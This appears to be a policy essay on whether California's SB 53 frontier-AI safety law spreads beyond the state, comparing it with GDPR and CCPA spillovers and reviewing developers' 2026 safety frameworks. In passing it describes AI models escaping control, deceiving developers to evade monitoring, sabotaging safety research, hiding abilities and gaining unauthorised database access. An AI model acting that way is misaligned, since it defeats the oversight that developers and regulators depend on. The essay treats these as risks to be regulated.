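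A company could also do more than its privacy policy promises. Frankenreiter asked privacy professionals whether services whose policies reserved rights for Europeans might grant those rights to others in practice, and all of the professionals dismissed the idea.

Frankenreiter also had no control group of websites that the GDPR could not have affected, so he cannot be certain what would have happened without it. Johnson's review of the economic literature, *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023), describes this as a general problem for research on the GDPR. Frankenreiter partly addresses it by showing that the changes clustered around one date and matched the law's specific requirements, which makes other causes unlikely for the new text in American policies. The problem affects his main finding less, because that finding compares how the same companies treated two groups of people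 at the same time.

A more serious limitation is that he mostly measured rights that people exercise individually, such as asking a company to delete their data. A company can easily check where each person lives before it agrees. Changes to a website's design may be harder to limit to one state's residents, and a privacy policy might not mention them.

### Fewer trackers, even where the EU's law did not apply

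Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) studied one such design change in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*. When someone opens a news page, the page usually contacts other companies' servers to fetch advertisements, play videos or count visitors. Each contact can pass on information about the visitor. Many of these companies also place a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same device later.

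Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, using records from a project that loads their homepages about twice a month. They grouped the sites by where the owner was based and whether the site had a European audience, which they judged from the site's web address, language and traffic rankings. For each group, they estimated how much the number of outside services changed immediately after the GDPR took effect, allowing for the existing trend.

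| Owner based in | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside services | Change in those placing cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the evidence for a Brussels effect because it shows websites cutting back on outside services even where the law didn't apply to them, although by less than a third as much as European sites with European audiences. The sites in that row had contacted an average of about 15 outside services, so a fall of 2.2% is roughly one fewer service for every three sites.

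The reduction also did not last. The use of outside services had been rising for years, and it soon resumed. By mid-November 2018, websites with no European connection were using far more outside services than just before the GDPR. Cookie use returned to its earlier level by October on sites outside the law's scope, but stayed below that level for longer on sites the law covered. It then fell again in all four groups, possibly because Apple and Firefox had released browsers that blocked many cookies.

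Some of the fall might have been due to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, which became public in March 2018. Peukert and colleagues checked this by analysing Facebook's servers separately from other companies' servers. Contacts with the other companies also fell when the GDPR took effect, so the scandal is unlikely to explain the whole change. But the researchers acknowledge that they cannot make strong claims about cause without a clear control group.

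These results are compatible with Frankenreiter's, because a company can remove an advertising tool from its homepage for every visitor and still delete data only for Europeans. Another reason is that Frankenreiter looked at some of the most visited sites in the United States, while the fall in outside services came mainly from less popular sites. Among sites based outside the EU with European audiences, those in the world's top 1,000 cut their use of outside services by only about 1%.

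The cost of treating visitors differently is also a doubtful explanation for the last row of the table. A website with no European audience has only one group of visitors, so it saves nothing by treating two groups alike. Its owner may have removed some tools out of caution, since it was unclear in 2018 how far the GDPR reached. Suppliers may also have changed their tools for all their customers. The measure of audience was rough, so some of these sites probably had a few European visitors.

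### The same websites seen from ten countries

By 2025, many popular websites used different numbers of trackers in different places. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), Yu, Yin and Zimmeck set up identical computers in ten countries and had each visit the same 525 popular websites in January 2025. A browser extension recorded every advertising, analytics and social media tracker that a site contacted within 60 seconds. Of the 525 sites, 420 loaded in all ten countries.

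These sites contacted an average of 4.8 trackers when visited from Germany and Spain, 50.5% fewer than the average of 9.7 for the eight countries outside the EU. The average was highest, at 11.7, for the American computer, which was in Los Angeles, even though California has one of the strictest privacy laws in the country.

The main reason is probably that European law forbids most tracking until the visitor agrees, while California's allows it until the visitor objects, and the computers neither agreed nor objected. When Yu and colleagues visited 36 of the sites by hand, ignoring the cookie notices reduced tracking by 48.5% in Germany and 21.1% in California, compared with accepting them. A German who clicks "accept" therefore loses much of the protection reflected in the 50.5% figure.

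The notices also show which companies treat visitors differently by country. Of the 420 sites, 119 displayed a notice in all ten countries, 97 in none, and 68 only in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues regard the 119 sites as evidence of a moderate Brussels effect, but describe the EU's law as mainly a "Brussels shield", which protects people in the EU without doing much for anyone else. They may still overestimate the Brussels effect, because the eight countries other than Germany and Spain have their own privacy laws, which generally require some kind of notice.

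A company no longer has to build its own system for separating visitors by location. In nearly a quarter of visits to the 420 sites, the page contacted a geolocation address belonging to OneTrust, which sells tools for managing consent. Suppliers like OneTrust can spread the cost of tracking many countries' laws over thousands of customers, which makes a separate European version cheaper for each customer.

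Google funded the research, which measured sites at only one point in time and so can show only that tracking varies with privacy laws. It is still strong evidence that companies can vary their services by location, because the same site behaved differently on identical computers in different places.

### California's opt-out link

Companies may find it harder to separate American states than countries, as Frankenreiter acknowledges. The best test is a rule in the California Consumer Privacy Act. Starting in 2020, it required covered businesses that sell personal data to put a link on their websites reading "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". In 2023 the state added "or Share" after "Sell" and allowed some alternatives, such as "Your Privacy Choices".

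Some websites detected where a visitor was and removed the link for people outside California. Van Nortwick and Wilson found this when they checked a million websites from locations in California and Massachusetts, according to a summary of their work in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024).

Tran, Frankenreiter and colleagues then looked at 1,016 popular websites about twice a month from January to July 2023. They used connections that made their computer appear to be in California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah or Illinois. The first four states had passed privacy laws, though not all were in force yet, while Illinois had nothing comparable. Of the websites, 581 showed the link in at least one state.

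| Where the website showed the link | Websites |
|---|---|
| All five states | 453 |
| California and Virginia | 55 |
| California, Virginia and Colorado | 25 |
| All except Illinois | 13 |
| California only | 9 |
| Other combinations | 26 |

So 78% of these websites showed the link even in Illinois, where no state law required it. Their wording suggests that California's law was the cause. The other states with a right to opt out let companies choose how to describe it, but most sites used California's phrases everywhere, much as sofa makers had put California's fire-safety label on furniture sold in other states.

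A minority of companies clearly decided state by state whether to show the link. The number of sites showing it in Colorado jumped as the 1 July start date of that state's law approached, and some companies added it there about six months after adding it in California. We would expect this from companies that extend a protection only when another state's law requires it.

California's influence also reached businesses that the act probably did not cover. Among for-profit companies with less than $25 million in annual revenue, 190 of 360 had the link. The act may have covered some of them because of how much data they handled, which Tran and colleagues could not check. Of the 496 larger American companies that the act probably did cover, 147 did not show the link even to Californians. Only 43 of those 147 said in their privacy policies that they did not sell personal data.

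Some companies showed the link to people outside California without giving them California's opt-out right. Walmart showed "Your Privacy Choices" to visitors in Illinois, but told those who clicked on it and chose Illinois as their home state that such requests were not available there and that Walmart was advocating for a national law. The telecommunications company Lumen let Californians stop both the sale and the sharing of their data, but offered Virginians a narrower choice. Tran and colleagues did not test how many companies did this, because they would have had to complete the opt-out process on each site. The 78% is therefore the share that displayed the link everywhere, and the share that gave everyone California's right must be lower.

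In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a federal privacy bill that would have overridden parts of California's law. Speaker Nancy Pelosi blocked the bill after opposition from the state. Tran and colleagues point out that this was clearly the right decision if companies give all Americans the rights that Californians have. If companies don't, Pelosi may have protected Californians at the expense of everyone else.

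Showing the same homepage in Illinois as in California costs a company almost nothing, but each person who opts out may reduce what it earns from selling data. A company can therefore show the opt-out link to everyone but let only residents of the state that requires it opt out. Walmart applied California's rule selectively just by asking visitors which state they lived in.

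## What SB 53 requires, and which duties stop at the state line

Walmart could limit California's opt-out right to Californians because each request came from a person with a home address. SB 53 mostly concerns how a developer manages the risks of its models and what it discloses about them. A developer usually does these things once for each model, wherever its users live.

The statute also has no clause limiting these duties to models that people in California use, although the legislature included one in an older law on training data. That law applies when a developer makes a system "publicly available to Californians", according to the bill digest on CalMatters.

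### Whom the law covers

The statute, which AGORA reproduces, defines a foundation model as a general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. The threshold of 10^26 operations separates frontier models from other foundation models, and the $500 million revenue threshold separates large frontier developers from other frontier developers. The revenue of a developer's affiliates, including parent companies and subsidiaries, also counts, so a rich company can't avoid the revenue threshold by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

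Of the companies that Brookings named as covered, OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Meta is based in Menlo Park, California. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to the same group as Google, which is based in Mountain View, California. Microsoft is based in Redmond, Washington, so it is the clearest test of whether the law reaches a company from another state. It is still uncertain exactly which companies the law covers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in putting the law into practice.

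Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
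- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore excludes a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, and it excludes a collapse in a company's share price. But the victims can be anywhere, so an attack that killed 60 people in Ohio would count the same as one in Los Angeles.

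### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it uses outside assessors. Another subject is how the company protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, from theft. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

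A developer can't confine its framework to California. Anyone can read it online, and the statute requires it to apply to the developer's frontier models, with no exception for those sold elsewhere, so a framework covering only a special Californian version would not comply.

A company could follow some parts of its framework only in California. It tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, and the results are the same for users in every state. But some safeguards run while people use the model, such as a filter that blocks questions about making a virus more infectious. The company could turn that filter on only for users who appear to be in California. Nothing in the text of SB 53 obviously prevents it from publishing a framework that promises the filter only to Californians.

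Safeguards against catastrophe are technically as easy to limit to one state as privacy rights are, but there is much less reason to do so. A weapon built in Nevada with the model's help could kill people in California, and an attacker could disguise their location. A company that promised to filter only in California would also be announcing that it had left the filter off for most of the country.

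The second public document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the developer. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in a system card or model card, which AI companies already publish for new models.

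Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The third party can be anywhere, so releasing a model only in Ohio would require the same report as releasing it in California.

Readers in Ohio can see the same published documents as readers in California, but developers can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They generally must describe what they removed and why, and they must keep the full version for five years.

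### What developers must tell the state

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The California Department of Technology directs developers to file reports through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

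The definition of an incident has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

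The reporting requirement leaves out some serious events. Ziosi and colleagues mention models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A developer would probably not have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive the developer. Developers must report stolen weights only once someone has died or been injured, and by then a warning might be of little use.

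A company must report incidents wherever they happen, but it has to send its 15-day report only to California. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the federal government or to "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own. From January 2027 the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information. An official in Ohio might learn from it that developers had reported three incidents, but not which companies were involved. The 24-hour duty may require a company to report outside California, because the appropriate authority for an emergency in Ohio could well be the Ohio police.

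Large frontier developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months unless they tell the Office of Emergency Services that they will follow another reasonable schedule. Legislators originally planned to make the assessments public, but late amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries, according to a California Legislature analysis.

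That amendment matters most for models that a company never releases. The company's framework must explain in general how it manages the risks of internal use, but the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys the model. California's officials therefore receive a summary of the model's risks, while the public, in California or any other state, may not know that the model exists.

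### Employees and penalties

The whistleblower rules are the easiest to apply in one state and not another, because they govern a company's relationship with individual employees. They protect employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop these employees from telling California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. It also may not punish them for doing so. The same late amendments removed contractors from this protection.

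Large frontier developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company, and must update them monthly on the investigation. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

The text does not expressly limit these rules to employees in California. It refers to "any workplace maintained by the frontier developer" and to remote workers. But the rules are part of California's Labor Code, and courts may be reluctant to apply a state's employment law to someone who lives and works elsewhere. A safety researcher in San Francisco is clearly protected, but a colleague in Redmond or London working on the same model may not be.

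A company could use different contracts for employees in California and those elsewhere. But running a separate anonymous reporting channel for Californian staff would probably cost more than letting everyone use the same one, so companies are likely to offer it to all employees. They have less reason to extend the ban on retaliation, because doing so gives up some power over employees whom California's law may not protect.

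Only California's attorney general can seek the Act's civil penalties, and only from large frontier developers. These developers can incur a penalty for failing to publish or file a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement that the Act prohibits, or breaking their own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before the late amendments. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. It is negligible for the largest companies, although several violations could add up and a lawsuit would attract bad publicity. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic release reports and report incidents, but the Act sets no civil penalty if they don't.

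The table shows how far a company could limit each duty to California.

| Duty | Who has it | Could a company limit it to California? | What people in other states get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Large frontier developers | No | The same document as Californians |
| Follow the framework | Large frontier developers | Partly, because some safeguards could depend on a user's location | Whatever the framework promises them |
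| Publish a report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | No | The same report as Californians |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | It must report incidents anywhere, but usually only to California | A yearly summary that names no companies |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | It sends them only to California | No direct access |
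| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers, with an anonymous channel at large ones | Probably, for staff who work elsewhere | Protection if a court or the company extends it |

SB 53's duty to publish documents already covers the whole company and all its frontier models, so companies don't really have to decide whether to extend it to other states. The duty therefore falls outside Frankenreiter's cost-based California effect, as does the EU's ban on the Honeywell merger. It could still be a de facto national standard, because people in Ohio get a document that only California required.

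### Moving away or keeping a model from Californians

A developer could not escape these duties by moving its headquarters to Texas, because the definitions depend on whether it has trained a frontier model, not on where it is based. Moving its safety staff might take them outside California's employment law, but the developer would still have to publish and report. There is little sign so far that AI companies are leaving. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) still counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies as based in the state, though it may have repeated the previous year's figure.

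It is less certain whether the Act reaches a company with no California office. Read literally, it covers any person who has trained a frontier model anywhere in the world. But the attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty, and a California court generally needs some connection between the company and the state before it can hear the case. Selling a product to many Californians would probably be enough. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) addressed its advice on the Act to companies that do business in California, a wider group than those with offices there. The whistleblower rules are also some evidence that an office isn't required, since they let an employee seek an injunction in a county where the company "transacts business".

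California can therefore almost certainly apply the law to Microsoft if it has trained a model above the threshold. The hard case is a developer abroad that has no staff, offices or paying customers in California, but whose model Californians can download for free. The text seems to cover that developer, but the state might be unable to enforce the law against it.

Keeping a model from Californians would not help a company with other ties to the state. The company would lose its Californian customers and still have to publish a framework, because the framework covers frontier models wherever people use them. It would also need a transparency report as soon as it released the model in another state. Only a developer with no other connection to California might gain by withdrawing, and it would give up a large market to avoid fairly cheap paperwork.

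This removes one of Josephson's reasons for doubting that a rule based on a computing threshold would spread, that a company could split off a less-trained version of a model. Under SB 53, offering Californians the smaller version would not free the company from its duties for the larger one, though the smaller version may be exempt from most of the law wherever it is offered.

### Models below the computing threshold

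Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a further statement that many of them used "considerably less". The post also reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This matters because SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning towards the threshold.

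Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer. The definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so one model above the threshold is enough, and the status does not expire. Kaplan's statement concerned most of the year's models, which suggests that at least one exceeded the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post, guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models did. If Anthropic is a frontier developer, its revenue makes it a large frontier developer.

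But being a large frontier developer does not bring all of a company's models under the law. For a Claude model below the threshold, the duties work out as follows:

- **Framework.** Anthropic must have one for its frontier models, but the framework does not have to cover this model.
- **Transparency report.** The Act does not require one, because only the release of a frontier model triggers the duty.
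- **Incident reports.** The Act encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models but doesn't require them to.
- **Internal use.** Anthropic does not have to assess this model for the summaries it sends to the state.
- **Whistleblowers.** The protection still applies. This part of the Act refers to foundation models, so an employee can report a catastrophic risk from a model of any size.

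The ban on false statements is harder to interpret. It covers statements about catastrophic risk, which this part of the Act defines in terms of frontier models, so it usually wouldn't cover a false claim about a smaller model's safety. But the Act also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. If Anthropic chose to include smaller models in its framework, a false statement about how it had tested one of them might break the law. It is similarly unclear whether the state could also penalise Anthropic for failing to carry out the tests.

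A developer that has never started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations has none of these duties, not even the duty to protect whistleblowers, however capable its models are.

The definition also leaves some doubt about which later training counts. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 1.5 × 10^25 to turn it into a programming assistant. The total is 9.5 × 10^25, just below the threshold. If the developer later trains the assistant with another 10^25 operations, the assistant becomes a frontier model. If the developer instead uses 1.5 × 10^25 to make a separate legal assistant from the same base model, the most natural reading is that neither assistant is a frontier model, although the developer has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in all.

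A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. The Act doesn't specify whether the computing that went into the large model counts toward the small model's total. The Act is clearer about fine-tuning, since a start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

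Better training methods make the threshold less useful every year. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic credited algorithmic progress, as well as reinforcement learning, with making its models more capable. Nesov gave an example with guessed figures. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer could now train an equally capable model with about 10^26. The newer model could fall just below the threshold, although it would pose much the same danger as Fable 5.0, which would be well above it.

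A lower threshold would bring more of these models under the law, but David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes one. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. He said leading models were at around 10^27 operations, which is hard to reconcile with what Kaplan wrote a few days later about most of Anthropic's models. His objection is also weaker against SB 53 than against a law with no revenue threshold, because small developers still would not need a framework if California lowered the computing threshold to 10^25. They would have to publish basic release reports, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

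California can change the threshold only by passing another law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53: The First Frontier AI Law, Explained*, earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definitions. The final version lets the Department of Technology only recommend changes. In doing so, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model whether the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check its result.

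These aims conflict. A developer can plan how much computing it will use to train a model, but it may not know what the model can do until training is done. Outsiders, however, have trouble measuring the computing used. Nesov had estimated that some of Anthropic's Opus models took 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. After Kaplan's post, he concluded that some were probably below the threshold.

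This uncertainty also makes it harder to tell whether California caused what a company did. SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a risk assessment for a model below the threshold, but the company may do so because it finds it easier to treat all its models alike. Since Anthropic has not said how much computing power most of its models used, outsiders often can't tell which of its reports the law required.

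A company could avoid the Act by keeping all its models below 10^26 operations, including those for customers outside California, because training even one larger model would bring it back under the law. California would then have changed AI development nationwide without anyone having to carry out the Act's duties. But there is no good reason to think the law caused Anthropic's lower compute figures, since Anthropic attributes them to efficiency and complying costs little compared with the value of a better model.

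### A duty to keep a policy

The Act does not set a level of safety that models must reach. According to a California Legislature analysis, it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans and requires them only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. In the earlier kettle example, the equivalent would be a law requiring manufacturers to publish a fire policy and follow it. A manufacturer that promised a cut-off switch and one that promised only a warning label would both comply, and shops in Ohio could sell both kettles.

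Publishing a policy is still a real obligation. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked mainly embarrassment. Now it also risks a penalty, and it must publicly explain any material change. People in other states benefit too, because a company's promises usually cover the whole model. But a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons on time. The penalty may also lead companies to make vaguer promises, since specific ones are easier to break.

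Ziosi and colleagues defend the general approach as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing quickly. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can then check their claims. But SB 53 itself does not require an outside audit. Developers must describe how they use third parties, but legislators had dropped an audit requirement from the bill, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

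By November 2026, the state's own advisers wanted to go further. Under the recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to the companies. It would also require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, widen incident reporting, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. None of this is law yet. If the legislature adopted it, compliance could cost much more than writing and following a framework does now, and developers would have a stronger reason to look for a way to comply only in California.

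## What the AI developers did in 2026, when only California's law was in force

The year 2026 is the best available test of SB 53's influence. The California law has applied since 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start in January 2027. From then on, a company that publishes a safety framework could be obeying any of the three.

The test is imperfect because companies may also have been responding to other laws. The EU's rules on general-purpose models applied to many of the same companies. New York's governor had signed that state's law in December 2025, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, so a company could have been preparing for New York's law while it complied with California's.

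Most of the large developers also already had their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with a published policy by December 2025. In these policies, companies typically name abilities that would make a model dangerous, promise stronger safeguards as a model approaches them, and set conditions for halting development if the safeguards aren't good enough.

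### What each company published

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and the risk that a model sabotages people's work or escapes their control. Anthropic wrote that much of the framework came from practices it had followed for years. It had described these practices since 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it kept as a separate, voluntary document.

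In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise in its voluntary policy to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. It explained in the new version that the overall danger depends on what several developers do, not just one. Anthropic had written the previous December that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. It abandoned this one openly, but apparently not because of the law, which probably did not oblige it to keep a promise made in the voluntary policy or to justify dropping it.

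Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises. The article calls the compliance framework significantly thinner than the voluntary policy because the framework defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards.

OpenAI took longer to write a document for the law, announcing its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect (OpenAI, 2026). Until then, it seems to have relied on its Preparedness Framework, an older voluntary policy that it still uses for practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the company's public summary of its safety measures under the EU's code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with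 the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Elon Musk's company xAI finished its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) just before the deadline; the document is dated 30 December 2025. Near the start, the company states that the framework complies with SB 53, and it quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk in full. It also attaches a training data disclosure under another California law.

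But xAI already had a safety policy. According to Gallagher, it had published a draft that was mostly placeholders in February 2025 and a more complete version that August. The December document appears to be a revision of an earlier text, since a stray footnote and page number interrupt one of its sentences. One of its main limits changed little from August, when xAI had also said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure.

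Google DeepMind, by contrast, updated its existing policy instead of writing a separate one for the law. It had published versions in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025, the last a week before Newsom signed SB 53. The next version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out on 17 April 2026. It has a new section on internal governance and more detail on managing risk, but neither its description of scope nor its list of changes mentions California. A footnote links to Anthropic's announcement about SB 53 as one of several sources on safety frameworks.

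*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes Google's decision to keep a single document and sees no need for the separate legal frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote. It also says the framework's governance section lacks detail, since Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree.

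Meta's update came at about the same time as Google's. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on 8 April, describes a more rigorous version of the company's original Frontier AI Framework. The same day, Meta announced a safety report for Muse Spark, the model it was launching. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April. If Muse Spark was above SB 53's computing threshold, the law required a report by the day of release, so the later date would be a problem unless Meta had already published an earlier version, as its 8 April announcement suggests.

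Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. But when Anthropic endorsed the bill, it named Microsoft among the developers that already took a similar approach to safety. The framework is therefore weak evidence that California changed what Microsoft did.

Amazon also had a policy before the law, according to METR. SB 53 covers Amazon only if it has trained a model above the threshold, so its policy is weak evidence about compliance.

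| Company | Safety policy before SB 53 took effect | Document published around or after the start date | Connection to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023 | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | Written for SB 53 and other legal requirements |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, fuller version in August | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 December 2025 | Names the law and quotes its definition of catastrophic risk |
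| Microsoft | Yes, according to Anthropic | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 | Timing is only weak evidence |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 8 April 2026 | Timing does not suggest one |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, since May 2024 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Footnote link to Anthropic's announcement |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Written for SB 53 and the EU's code |

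It is unclear whether SB 53 covers any Chinese or European developers, because outsiders often don't know how much computing power a company used. This matters to the claim that the law is a national standard, since people across the country can download Chinese models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described open-source models, many of them Chinese, as only months behind the best closed ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

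### Whether the promises stop at California's border

Anyone can read a published framework, so a better test of the law's national reach is whether a company promises the same safeguards everywhere. In their frameworks, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind do not distinguish between users in California and users in other states. OpenAI makes one of its companies responsible for complying with SB 53 "for covered models in the United States", even though no other state's law required a framework in 2026.

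OpenAI treats Europe differently in some respects. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it promises to update its safety report if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting a model's risks no longer hold. It also promises to write a plan to correct any failure to follow the EU's code. It makes neither promise specifically for SB 53. OpenAI therefore separates European duties from American ones within a single document, but it does not separate California from the rest of the country.

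xAI varies its safeguards according to who the customer is. It may give trusted partners and government agencies abilities that it withholds from the public, and it may offer businesses different features from people using its mobile app. None of these distinctions depends on which state a customer lives in.

xAI also tells all its employees that they can report breaches of the framework anonymously and that it will protect them from retaliation. This is more informative than a published framework, because a company could more easily limit such a promise to staff in California, although xAI might have made it without the law.

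These documents show what companies promised, but outsiders can check only part of what the companies did. A company could publish one framework for the whole country without following it in any state.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a new programming model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that this rating required safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

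OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the extra safeguards applied only when a model could also work independently for long periods. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and the company's own experts agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

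The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks without help. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that works on AI laws, thought the framework's wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plans and change them.

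The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. So the public could not tell whether anyone with legal powers was examining the complaint.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had anticipated this difficulty, noting that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and that enforcement therefore depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In this case, a watchdog called the Midas Project found the alleged violation by comparing OpenAI's framework with the safety report for the model. OpenAI had published both kinds of document before SB 53, so the Midas Project could have made the same comparison without the law, but SB 53 added the possibility of a penalty.

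The penalty may have made OpenAI more careful about which promises it put in its legal framework. The Frontier Governance Framework, published three months after the complaint, does not require particular safeguards against deception or sabotage at a given level of cybersecurity risk. Instead, OpenAI promises to adapt its safeguards to each model and not to release one whose remaining risks are unacceptable. A similar complaint might now be harder to prove under SB 53. Anthropic had divided its promises between a legal and a voluntary document in much the same way. In both cases, people in other states get the text that California requires, but some of the more specific promises are probably voluntary.

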